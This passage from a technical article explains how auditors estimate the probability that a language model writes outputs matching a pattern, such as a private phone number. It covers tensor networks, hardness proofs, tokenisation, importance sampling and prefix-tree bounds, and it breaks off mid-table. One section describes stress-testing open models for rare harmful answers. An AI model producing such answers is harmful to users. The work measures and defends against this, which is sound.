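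Ambiguity matters in practice because the obvious way to write "contains t", .\*t.\*, is ambiguous whenever t can occur twice. Every ambiguous expression has an unambiguous equivalent, as Miller and colleagues note, but it may be much longer. An auditor can avoid writing it out by keeping one D × D matrix for each state of a deterministic automaton, as in the product construction.

The example also shows that rescaling the weights changes the probability over all lengths. Halving both squared weights, to 0.15 and 0.10, does not change the relative probabilities of strings of the same length, so a string of three letters still contains an a with probability 0.936. But halving makes short strings more likely, and the probability of an a over all lengths falls from 0.375 to 0.167. A probability over all lengths is therefore meaningful only if γ is fixed as part of the model, for instance by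 training.

The theorem also assumes sampling from the model's own distribution. Temperature and top-k depend nonlinearly on the D numbers carried forward, so the linear maps no longer apply, just as the simple recursion fails for a hidden Markov model with top-k.

### Drawing only the outputs that match

Miller and colleagues use the same matrices to generate text that matches an expression. At each choice between alternatives, their algorithm picks a branch with probability equal to its share of the sum. At each repetition, it uses the sums to choose whether to stop or continue. They prove that for an unambiguous expression, this gives an unbiased sample from the model's matching outputs. With an ambiguous expression, strings that match in several ways come up too often.

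Every sample from the restricted sampler contains a private number, however rarely the model writes one. In addition to computing the probability, an auditor can therefore see whether the number tends to appear after a clinic's name or in a list of contacts. The sampler can also fill a gap between a given beginning and end, which a left-to-right model can't do directly.

### Pattern probabilities as training penalties

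Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how badly the model predicts its training text. P(R) is differentiable, so a developer can add it to the loss. Miller and colleagues suggest doing this for a list of phrases from a dataset of abusive language, to make the model less likely to produce them. To reduce gender bias, they suggest penalising the gap |P(R₁) − P(R₂)| between paired phrases such as "his career" and "her career". They also suggest adding −log P(R) to make the model more likely to follow a required format, such as valid variable names in a programming language.

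They did not test the penalties for abusive language or gender bias. For abusive phrases, they write the pattern as .\*S.\*, where S is the list of phrases, so the literal calculation would give the expected number of matches. This number would still work as a penalty because it is never smaller than the probability of at least one match, so pushing it towards zero pushes the probability towards zero too.

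The gap between paired phrases is harder to penalize correctly, because two phrases can have the same expected count but different probabilities of appearing. This happens with "aa" and "ab" in a string of four letters, each equally likely to be "a" or "b". A penalty based on the ambiguous expressions would treat such a pair as balanced.

Penalising the absolute gap also does little to correct imbalances between rare phrases. If one phrase has probability 0.000001 and its counterpart 0.0000001, the first is ten times as likely, but the penalty is less than a millionth. Penalising the difference between the logarithms would avoid this. Neither penalty accounts for context, so a model could satisfy both while writing "his career" mostly about surgeons and "her career" mostly about nurses.

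### What the experiments tested

Miller and colleagues first tested whether the model could learn simple formal languages. They used five Tomita grammars, standard sets of binary strings for testing grammar learning, and the Motzkin grammar, in which brackets must balance and zeros may appear anywhere. For comparison, they trained hidden Markov models, LSTMs (a type of recurrent neural network) and small two-layer transformers. Training strings had at most 15 symbols, and the models then had to generate longer ones. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 generated strings that followed the grammar.

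| Rule | Length generated | Matrix product state | Hidden Markov model | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 0s and of 1s (Tomita 5) | 30 | 99.9 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 (Tomita 6) | 30 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| Form 0\*1\*0\*1\* (Tomita 7) | 30 | 89.4 | 79.3 | 29.1 | 10.0 |
| Balanced brackets (Motzkin, 10,000 training strings) | 50 | 91.6 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

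Half of all binary strings of length 30 satisfy the Tomita 5 rule, and about a third satisfy the Tomita 6 rule. So the other three models did no better than chance on Tomita 5, and no model beat chance on Tomita 6. A hidden Markov model can represent the Tomita 5 language exactly, yet the matrix product state learned it much more easily, which surprised Miller and colleagues. They attributed the transformers' poor results to the small training sets, so the comparison is weak evidence about large language models. With only 1,000 training strings, the matrix product state itself scored 32.5% on balanced brackets of length 50.

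The only test on real text used about 4,000 email addresses from a collection of fraudulent emails. The model had a bond dimension of 50. The added term, which rewarded strings of the form name@site.tld, raised the share of correctly formatted samples from 35.4% to 37.2%. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next character of unseen addresses, fell from 7.8 to 7.3.

These gains are small. With 1,000 samples per model, as in the grammar tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points, which is more than the 1.8-point improvement. Sampling was also unnecessary, because the expression for an address is unambiguous and computing P(R) would have given both shares exactly.

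Restricted sampling produced only strings with the right format, as the theorem predicts. Before training the strings were random, such as k90@4riuh2600xz1.wz, and afterwards they looked more like real addresses, such as sail203@yahoo.com.

### Scaling up

For an expression of L characters, an alphabet of d symbols and a bond dimension of D, restricted sampling takes time proportional to L × d × D³ on average, and so does applying the expression's map. Doubling D makes the calculation take eight times as long. The calculation is trivial for an alphabet of 100 characters and D = 50. With GPT-2's vocabulary and D = 1,000, the matrices would hold about 50 billion numbers, and applying the map for "any token" once would take about 10¹⁴ multiplications.

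Miller and colleagues named this cubic scaling as one obstacle to building real language models. The other was that nobody had established how best to train large tensor networks by gradient descent. They expected engineering work to overcome both.

One part of the training problem is that multiplying many matrices together quickly produces numbers too large for a computer to store. Abdel Hameed and Rabusseau (2025) have since solved this part in *Efficient Probabilistic Tensor Networks*. They found that ordinary training failed after two updates on sequences of 100 positions. When they divided by a scale factor after each multiplication and stored the factor's logarithm, training ran for all 1,000 planned updates on sequences of 10,000 positions.

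They tested the method on handwritten digits and on 20 standard datasets with up to 1,556 variables, but not on language. On the digits, their best model with non-negative entries fitted unseen images better than the squared version, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.136 compared with 0.168 (lower is better). PixelCNN, a neural network for images, did better still, at 0.104.

Progress on ordinary text has been slower. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling Using Tensor Trains*, used two small datasets with about 0.9 million and 2.1 million training tokens. Their model updates its state by multiplication, then applies a softmax to predict the next token. The softmax divides by a total that changes with the history, so the sums no longer have a closed form.

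Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *What's in a Tree?*, training several models on 529 million tokens of simple children's stories. The models included the uniform matrix product state, with bond dimensions up to 131, and the model of Su and colleagues. Both did worse at every context length than the tree-gram, a new model with about as many parameters that merges the preceding tokens in a tree. With a context of 32 tokens, the model of Su and colleagues was the best of the tensor networks, but its loss was 0.95 nats per token higher than the tree-gram's, making its perplexity about 2.6 times as high. The tree-gram did worse than deep transformers.

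Most current work on tensors in language models has a different aim. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) mainly covers ways to compress, speed up or adapt transformers by replacing their large weight matrices with products of smaller tensors. Tarasov and colleagues warn that such a factorisation is not a probability distribution over text. The compressed transformer also keeps its softmax and other nonlinear steps, so the rules for turning a regular expression into linear maps don't apply to it.

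## Why does the exact method break down for transformer language models?

The exact methods for Markov chains, hidden Markov models and tensor networks compress the text so far into a small state. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2, Llama and most current chatbots, has no such state. It computes each next-token distribution from every earlier token in its context window, the longest text it can take as input.

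Two texts can share a state only if every continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. In a Markov chain over words, "The clinic's number is" and "The pharmacy's number is" share a state because both end in "is". A transformer can assign different probabilities to the digits that follow each text, so the calculation has to track the two separately. The possible outputs then form a tree with V branches at each token, where V is the vocabulary size, and the branches never rejoin.

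The exact method breaks down even for very simple patterns. For example, computing the probability that a text of T tokens ends in "love" requires a sum over roughly Vᵀ texts, where V is the vocabulary size (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*). If every token were independent of the others, one lookup would give the answer, but such a model would write very poor text.

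Recurrent neural networks, an older design, carry forward a fixed-size vector. But its entries are real numbers that depend on the whole history, as Boyd and colleagues point out, so different histories generally lead to different vectors. Tensor networks also carry forward real numbers, but summing over histories works for them only because every step is linear.

A transformer with a limited context window is still formally a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats each text that fits in the window as one state. A toy model with two symbols and a window of three has 14 states, and the paper gives its full transition matrix. For GPT-3, the matrix has about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries. The chain also doesn't reduce the computation for short outputs, because until the window is full, each state is the whole text so far, which makes the chain the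 same as the tree of possible outputs.

### How fast the tree grows

Boyd and colleagues worked out how much computation a neural model needs to answer several basic questions. The last column applies their formulas to GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for K = 4.

| Question | Cost | GPT-2, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the next token? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the K-th token a given token? | Vᴷ⁻¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
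| Does a given token first appear at step K? | (V−1)ᴷ⁻¹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Does A appear before B within K steps? | (V−2)ᴷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Does a given token appear exactly n times in K steps? | (K choose n) × (V−1)ᴷ⁻ⁿ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ for n = 1 |

The formula for "A before B" gives an upper limit well above the actual number of paths. Each path ends with A, so only the tokens before A vary, and the actual number is again about 1.3 × 10¹⁴.

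For the first appearance of a token, each path needs its own forward pass at the last step. A machine that runs 10,000 forward passes per second would need about five seconds for K = 2, three days for K = 3 and 400 years for K = 4. In a transformer, each pass also takes longer as the text grows.

With a smaller vocabulary, the exact method still becomes impractical, but at a longer horizon. Most of Boyd and colleagues' experiments used models with 29 to 98 possible events, such as the actions of students in an online course. They computed exact answers only up to K = 4 and used a very large importance sample to approximate the true value beyond that. With 98 events, the number of paths on which a given event first appears at step K is 912,673 for K = 4 and about 7 × 10¹⁹ for K = 11, the longest horizon in their main comparison.

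### A model whose output counts solutions

The recursion for Markov chains avoids walking through the tree, but there is strong evidence that no algorithm can do this for every neural model. The argument uses Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A solution is an assignment of values to the variables that makes the formula true.

Imagine a model that first writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, as the values of m variables. It then checks whether those values satisfy a particular formula, and writes "yes" if they do and "no" if they don't. Each of the 2ᵐ assignments is equally likely, so

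P("yes") = (number of solutions) / 2ᵐ.

For the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b)", the assignment 000 fails the first part, and 110 and 111 fail the second. The other five of the eight assignments are solutions, so the model writes "yes" with probability 5/8.

To compute a next-token distribution, the model only has to check the one assignment it has just written, and a two-state automaton can detect the pattern, which is a single word. Calculating P("yes") is still hard, because multiplying it by 2ᵐ gives the number of solutions, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments to check one by one.

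Counting the solutions of a formula is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every counting problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. Such a method would also quickly determine whether a formula has any solutions, which would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, so the hardness results depend on this or similar assumptions.

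In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove the result with an end-of-sequence token in place of "yes". They therefore show that calculating the probability that an output has exactly a given length is #P-hard. A very simple regular expression describes these outputs, so the problem remains #P-hard even if auditors are restricted to simple patterns. Calculating the probability that a line of verse has a given number of syllables is also #P-hard, because a fixed length is the special case in which every token has one syllable.

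The paper's model gives some tokens probability exactly 0 or 1. A softmax cannot do this, but it can come close enough to recover the exact count. For 100 variables, a logit 100 higher than all the others makes the total error far smaller than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so rounding P("yes") to the nearest multiple of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives the count.

The theorem is about the worst case. Real language models are not trained to test random assignments, and they may have regularities that make some pattern probabilities easy to compute. A practical exact method would have to find and use these regularities, because computing next-token probabilities is not enough. The theorem also doesn't affect patterns at the start of the output. Pachet and Roy note that a fixed beginning causes no difficulty, since the model can continue from it.

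### Which approximations are possible

An auditor may not need the exact value. Whether an approximation is feasible depends on how one measures its error.

An additive error of 0.01 means that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability. Sampling achieves this cheaply for any model and any pattern that a program can check. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the number of responses needed for an additive error ε with 95% confidence is at most

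M = ln(40) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01, this is about 18,400 samples, regardless of the vocabulary size, the horizon or the probability itself. That is enough to tell whether a model writes a private number in 2% or 20% of its responses. An estimate within 0.01 is of little use if the true probability is one in a million.

A bound on relative error limits the ratio between the estimate and the true probability. A method that guaranteed an estimate within a factor of two for every model would have to return zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Applied to the model that writes "yes", it would therefore determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. The same argument applies to a factor of a million, because any multiple of zero is zero.

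The softmax doesn't make the auditor's problem easier either. With 100 variables and one solution, P("yes") is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and with no solution it can be a billion times smaller. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would distinguish these cases, but sampling can't, because it would take around 10³⁰ responses to see one "yes" even when there is a solution. Sampling gives good relative estimates of large probabilities, but it seems impossible for a fast method to guarantee a relative error however small the probability is.

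Researchers knew about this kind of hardness before language models. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that a Bayesian network, a standard way to describe how variables depend on one another, is an autoregressive model of fixed-length strings. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that even approximating probabilities in such networks is NP-hard.

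Lin and colleagues also studied models that write hidden text before the visible text. The probability of a visible text is then a sum over all hidden texts that could come before it. They prove that for some models of this kind, deciding whether a visible text has nonzero probability is NP-complete. Chatbots that write out their reasoning before answering have the same form, so computing the probability of even one fixed answer requires a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

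### Conditioning on a pattern

The tensor-network sampler could restrict its samples to outputs that match a pattern, which is also hard to do with a transformer. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that should never write the token "bad" but should otherwise behave as before. Deleting "bad" from each next-token distribution and rescaling the rest keeps the token out of the output, but produces the wrong distribution over outputs.

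Suppose the model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then writes "bad" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Among the outputs without "bad", 10% start with A and 90% with B. But removing "bad" from the options at each step still leaves A and B with probability 0.5 each. To choose them in the right proportions, the sampler would need the probability that the rest of the output avoids "bad" after each one, which is a pattern probability.

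Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, there are efficient autoregressive models and easily checked properties for which no efficient autoregressive model represents the original model's distribution conditioned on the property. Their proof uses a model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a check that keeps only correct solutions. A model with the right conditional distribution would give zero probability to every puzzle that has no solution, so computing a puzzle's probability would solve an NP-hard problem.

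Sampling outputs from the original model and discarding those that don't contain the pattern gives the correct distribution. But this takes an average of 1/p attempts for each output kept, where p is the probability of the pattern.

Filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending raises the same difficulty, because the ending is a condition on tokens that come after the ones being generated. Pachet and Roy show that any exact method of filling the gap from left to right by adjusting the model's next-token probabilities has to compute #P-hard quantities. Practical systems use approximations or train a separate model for the task.

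Without a limit on output length, no algorithm can answer certain questions about a model. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every simple recurrent network with a softmax output, whether the probabilities of the network's finite outputs add up to one. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of stopping shrinks so quickly that finite outputs have a total probability below 15%.

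Finding the single most likely output is also undecidable in general, and it is NP-complete when the output length has a polynomial limit. Boyd and colleagues cite these results as evidence that pattern probabilities are hard to compute. The counting argument is more direct evidence, because a pattern's probability is a sum over many outputs and these results concern only the most likely one.

### One string, many token sequences

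Auditors usually look for patterns of characters in text that models generate as tokens. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* by Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) gives an example with the vocabulary a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. A model with this vocabulary can spell "cab" in four ways: cab, ca + b, c + ab and c + a + b. The probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities of all four.

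Most language models use a vocabulary built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Applying the same merges in order gives every text one standard, or canonical, tokenisation. Models are usually trained on this form, and people usually compute a text's probability from this form alone. But a model can also generate the same text as other sequences of tokens.

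The same string can often be split into tokens in many ways. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to write the word "Tokens" with Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to write their paper's abstract. They prove that computing a string's total probability across all its tokenizations is #P-hard. The exact calculation can therefore be intractable even when the pattern is a single string, if that string is given in characters.

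The proof that finding the *most likely* tokenisation is NP-complete encodes a logical formula as a string. The string repeats "abc" once for each variable, then has one "d" for each clause, the parts of the formula that must all be true. The vocabulary allows "abc" to be split as a + bc or ab + c, which stand for true and false, so choosing a tokenisation amounts to assigning a value to every variable. The model gives each "d" a high probability if those values satisfy the corresponding clause and a low one otherwise. The #P-hardness proof also matches tokenisations with assignments, but counts the assignments that satisfy the formula.

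A pattern can also start or end in the middle of a token. If a model writes "concatenate" as con + caten + ate, the string "cat" ends inside the token "caten", so a search for the tokens that normally spell "cat" would miss it. The same problem affects telephone numbers, because a token may contain several digits or a digit and the punctuation next to it.

The automaton can handle token boundaries. It reads a token's characters in order, so the whole token can be treated as a single transition between states. For GPT-2 and the nine-state automaton for telephone numbers, a table of 50,257 × 9 entries, about 450,000, covers every case. With a Markov chain over tokens, the exact recursion can use this table to include every tokenisation. Sampling also avoids the problem if the auditor converts each response to text before checking it. With a transformer, the table locates matches correctly but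 doesn't make the tree any smaller.

### How much the other tokenisations matter

For ordinary text, the canonical tokenisation usually has almost all the probability. Geh and colleagues searched for more likely tokenisations of a short English sentence under three models and found none. But there are exceptions. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenisation Hyp + nop + atu + rist has only 0.0004 of the total probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist has 0.9948. An auditor who scored only the canonical tokenisation would get a probability for the word about 2,500 times too low.

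Chirkova and colleagues used importance sampling over tokenisations to estimate the full probability of longer texts, up to 800 tokens, under GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. In most cases, including the other tokenisations changed the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the text's probability) by no more than about 0.5%. For GPT-2 the change was 0.30% on news and 0.45% on Wikipedia, but 1.56% on tweets and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM it was 0.10% on French and 1.31% on Basque. Long, rare words seem to account for part of the difference.

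A small percentage difference in log-likelihood can mean a large difference in probability. If a text has a log-likelihood of −200, a gap of 0.5% is 1, so the true probability is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times the canonical one. The factor grows quickly with length. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.0050 bits per character, which adds up to 16 bits over 800 tokens (about 3,200 characters), or a factor of about 65,000.

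For text that a model is likely to write, the correction is small. The *Gatsby* continuation with probability 0.1431 has a log-likelihood of about −1.94, and a 0.5% gap in log-likelihood would raise its probability only to 0.1445. Leaving out tokenisations can only lower the total, so the canonical probability is a lower bound on the string's probability.

### Converting tokens to characters

An auditor can convert the whole model into one that gives a distribution over the next character, instead of scoring one string at a time. The main step is to find the probability that the output begins with certain characters. With the small vocabulary above, an output that begins with "ca" must begin with one of four token sequences: ca, cab, c + a or c + ab. The sequences cab and c + ab count even though they run past the end of "ca". No output begins with more than one of the four, so their probabilities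 can be added to get the probability for "ca". Dividing the probability for "cab", found the same way, by the probability for "ca" gives the probability that "b" follows "ca".

*Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to any conversion that a finite-state transducer can carry out, without changing the language model. A transducer is a finite automaton that writes output as it reads. It can turn tokens into bytes (the units in which computers store characters), capital letters into lowercase, or DNA letters into the amino acids they encode.

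For example, lowercasing the model's output gives the probability of a word regardless of capitalisation. Under GPT-2, the token sequences that become "hello" when lowercased have a total probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, of which the most likely sequence accounts for 4.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Some conversions require more care because later text can change earlier output. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that replaces "bad" with "ungood". To find the probability that the converted text begins with "ba", one adds up the probabilities of all model outputs that begin with "ba" and either end there or continue with any letter except "d". Outputs that begin with "bad" are excluded because the rule changes their beginning to "ungood".

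An exact calculation is possible if every such sum has finitely many terms. The sums are finite when converting tokens to bytes or DNA to amino acids, but not when converting tokens to the words of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, because its rules for separating words and punctuation depend on what follows. The number of terms in a finite sum can still grow exponentially with the length of the text, so in practice Snæbjarnarson and colleagues drop unlikely candidates while keeping the discarded probability within a chosen limit.

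The methods give different kinds of answer for the probability that the output begins with a certain string:

| Method | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Score the canonical tokenisation | Lower bound |
| Add up all token sequences that cover the string | Exact, but practical only for short strings |
| Sample tokenisations | Statistical estimate |
| Convert tokens to bytes and drop unlikely candidates | Lower bound |
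| Convert tokens to Penn Treebank words and drop unlikely candidates | Lower bound |

Each next-character probability of a converted model is a ratio of two such sums. If both sums are lower bounds, the ratio can be too high or too low.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested the conversion to bytes on about 7,700 bytes of Wikipedia text, with four models of up to 14 billion parameters. Leaving out fewer unlikely candidates brought the next-byte distributions closer to a reference but made the calculation slower. When the fewest were left out, the calculation couldn't reach the end of the text for some models because the number of candidates became too large. The reference also left out unlikely candidates, so the comparison shows that the results stabilize but doesn't measure how far they are from the exact values.

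Converting the model to characters or bytes solves the spelling problem, but the exact method still needs a tree of possible outputs because the new model's next character depends on everything before it. A tree over bytes has at most 256 branches at each point, but it is several times deeper for the same text. Sixteen bytes hold about as much English text as four GPT-2 tokens, but they allow about 3 × 10³⁸ outputs, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁸ for the tokens.

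### What can still be calculated exactly

The probability of one given token sequence is still easy to calculate for a transformer, and the work on memorised passages relies on this. If a chatbot writes out its reasoning, the sequence has to include that reasoning.

Exact sums are also possible when the pattern allows few tokens at each position. Suppose a model can write each digit and the hyphen only as a separate token. The probability that its response *begins* with any telephone number of three digits, a hyphen and four digits is a sum over ten million sequences. Many of these sequences begin with the same tokens, so the sum needs only about 1.1 million forward passes, which take less than two minutes at 10,000 per second. If any one token may come before the number, and the vocabulary is the size of GPT-2's, the time rises to about 65 days, and with any two tokens before it, to almost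 9,000 years.

For a pattern that may appear anywhere, the horizon has to be very short. With GPT-2, a horizon of one token takes one forward pass, and a horizon of two tokens takes about 50,000.

A decoding scheme that removes unlikely tokens makes the tree narrower. With top-k decoding and k = 40, an auditor can cover every output of six tokens with about 105 million forward passes, which take three hours at the same speed. Ten tokens would take about 850 years. With k = 2, twenty tokens take less than two minutes. The resulting probabilities are exact only for the truncated scheme, because ordinary sampling can still produce outputs that the scheme rules out.

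## How well do guided sampling and search recover the probability for a large model?

Adding up the probabilities of every matching output from a transformer is impractical beyond a few tokens, but an auditor can examine selected outputs instead. In guided sampling, the auditor samples from a process that favours the pattern, then corrects for this bias. In a search, the auditor looks for the most probable matching outputs and adds up their exact probabilities. Boyd and colleagues tested both approaches, and a combination of the two, on neural models in 2022.

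### Sampling only the outputs that match

The sampler generates text with the original model, but at each step it removes every token that would break the pattern and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Every output then matches the pattern, but the outputs come up in the wrong proportions, as in the earlier example of the forbidden token "bad". Each output therefore needs a correcting weight.

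Let p(y) be the probability of output y under the model and q(y) its probability under the sampler. Then

P(pattern) = Σ p(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)], summed over every matching output y.

The sum on the right is the average of p(y)/q(y) over the sampler's outputs, so the auditor draws M outputs and takes the mean of their ratios. This is importance sampling, and its estimate is correct on average.

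The ratio is easy to compute. Let zₖ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step k. The sampler divides each allowed token's probability by zₖ, so for an output of K tokens

p(y) / q(y) = z₁ × z₂ × … × z_K.

The forward pass that chooses the next token also supplies zₖ, so the weight takes no extra runs of the model.

Suppose the private telephone number is a single token, and the auditor wants the probability that it first appears as the third token. The sampler excludes the number from the first two steps and forces it at the third. On one path, the model gives the number probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 at the three steps, so the weight is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.10, or about 0.097. On another path, where the text is now about opening hours, the last probability might be 0.001 and the weight about 0.001. Plain sampling would record only a hit or a miss for each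 sample. Each path also gives values for the first and second positions. On the first path, the three values add up to about 0.127, which is the path's contribution to the estimate that the number appears anywhere in the three tokens.

No zₖ can exceed 1, so every weight lies between 0 and 1. Because the weights have mean P, their variance is at most P(1−P), which is the variance of a single plain sample scored 1 if it contains the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The restricted sampler is therefore never less precise than plain sampling with the same number of outputs. When Boyd and colleagues used GPT-2 to estimate how soon a sentence would end, up to 30 tokens ahead, the variance was about six times lower than with plain sampling for the same amount of computation. On their other datasets, the advantage shrank as they looked further ahead.

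A long pattern that can start anywhere is harder to estimate. If the horizon is 50 tokens and the number is eight tokens long, nearly every token is still allowed for the first 42 steps. The sampler writes ordinary text and then has to force the number into the last eight steps, usually where it makes no sense. Almost all the weights are therefore close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few outputs in which the model produced the number without being forced, just as in plain sampling. The auditor can avoid this by scoring the number at every position of each sampled text and adding up the results, which takes an extra forward pass per position.

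### Adding up the likeliest matches

Beam search keeps a limited set of partial outputs, extends each one by a token and retains the most probable extensions. Boyd and colleagues restrict it to allowed tokens, so every output it keeps to the end is a match with a known probability. The outputs are all different, so the sum of their probabilities is a sound lower bound on the pattern probability.

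The lower bound from beam search can be far too low. Boyd and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia and estimated the probability, under GPT-2, that a given token would appear for the first time four steps later, using about 1,000 forward passes per estimate. Beam search had a median relative error of 82%, so it typically found only 18% of the probability. Importance sampling had a median relative error of 13%. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.002, but too large to distinguish 0.0010 from 0.0011.

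The difference comes from entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A beam of ten finds 1% of the total if a thousand matching outputs are equally likely, but nearly all of it if one output has nearly all the probability. Boyd and colleagues tested this by raising the temperature of a model that predicts which mobile app a person will open next. As the distribution became more even, beam search's error approached 100% and importance sampling's error approached zero. At very high temperatures, every token is almost equally likely whatever came before, so the weights are nearly the same and even a small sample gives an accurate average.

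A hybrid method starts with a beam search and adds up the exact probabilities of the outputs it finds. It then removes those outputs from the sampler, rescales the remaining probabilities and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that the search missed. On four datasets with 29 to 98 possible events, the hybrid was more accurate than beam search or importance sampling alone at every horizon from 3 to 11 steps.

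They also designed a beam search that keeps enough partial outputs to cover a fixed share of the sampler's probability, which limits how much the search can miss. But the number of partial outputs grew exponentially with the horizon, and they left this version out of the comparison.

### Sampling from an altered model

Restricting the next token requires knowing which tokens would break the pattern. A classifier that judges whether a complete response is harmful doesn't give an auditor this information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) draw responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer y by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and count harmless answers as zero.

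Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, but in 10,000 ordinary samples per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Importance sampling matched the estimates from those large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They report that 500 responses drawn this way are enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. At that probability, 500 ordinary responses would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answer.

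Agreement with the reference values is much weaker evidence at the low end of this range. At a probability of 0.0001, the 10,000 ordinary responses used for comparison contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value for a single request has a relative standard error of about 100%. At a probability of 0.01, the error is 10%.

These weights can also exceed 1, unlike those of Boyd and colleagues. If the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often, a single such answer can have a very large weight. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the altered model with the original.

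A newer method samples from the original model instead of an altered one. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel and periodically shift more of the sampling to prefixes that look more likely to lead to the rare event. In weighted ensemble methods, the copies of a promising prefix share its original weight, so copying it doesn't inflate the estimate. The gain depends on how well the auditor can recognise a promising prefix, which is difficult if a telephone number appears without warning.

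### Regular expressions as queries

*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) introduced ReLM, a system that lets auditors query GPT-2 with regular expressions. ReLM converts the expression into an automaton that reads whole tokens and covers every tokenisation of each matching string, or only the canonical one if the auditor chooses.

ReLM can draw matches at random or list them from most to least probable. To list them, it treats the negative logarithm of each token's probability as a distance, so the most probable string is the shortest path and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. Adding up the probabilities of the listed strings would give a lower bound on the total probability, as in beam search.

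The paper audits GPT-2 for memorised web addresses, gender bias, toxic language and language understanding. ReLM found valid web addresses 15 times as fast as the best random-sampling setup, partly because its ordered list contains no duplicates. The results of the bias audit, which completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, depended on which token sequences counted. With canonical tokenisation, GPT-2 associated medicine and art with women and engineering and computer science with men. When ReLM allowed all tokenisations and had the model generate the whole sentence, "art" was the most common answer for both, apparently because an unusual tokenisation of "trained" tended to lead to words that begin with "art", such as "artificial".

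### Bounds from a tree of prefixes

Beam search gives no upper bound because it discards outputs without recording their probability. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, does record it. The program checks properties such as "the response contains no private number". Once a response has broken such a rule, no later token can undo the violation, so the program doesn't need to extend that response.

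BEAVER builds a tree of prefixes, starting from the empty output. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished prefix and runs one forward pass to get the probability of every next token. If a new branch contains the number, its whole probability counts as a violation, whatever tokens might follow. If a branch ends without the number, it counts as safe. BEAVER adds all other branches to the list of unfinished prefixes.

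At any moment, the probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the violating branches and at most 1 minus that of the safe ones. (Wadhwa and colleagues bound the opposite event, that the response satisfies the property.) The gap between the two bounds is the probability that BEAVER hasn't resolved yet. Each step can only narrow the interval, so an auditor can stop at any time and still have sound bounds.

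Current models often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so keeping every branch would take too much memory. In the experiments, BEAVER keeps only the most likely tokens after each prefix, enough to make up 99% of the probability but never more than 500. It also keeps at most 10,000 unfinished prefixes. It adds the probability of everything it drops to a running total, the pruned mass, which counts as unresolved for the rest of the run. The bounds remain sound, but the gap between them cannot shrink below the pruned mass.

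Suppose again that the private number is a single token. The first forward pass gives "Call" a probability of 0.60, "The" 0.25 and the number 0.10, and BEAVER prunes the remaining 0.05. The most probable unfinished prefix is now "Call". The model then writes "us" with probability 0.50, stops with probability 0.25 and writes the number with probability 0.20, and BEAVER prunes the last 0.05. Multiplying these four probabilities by the 0.60 for "Call" gives 0.30, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.03.

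| Forward passes | Safe | Unfinished | Pruned | Contains the number | Bounds on the pattern probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
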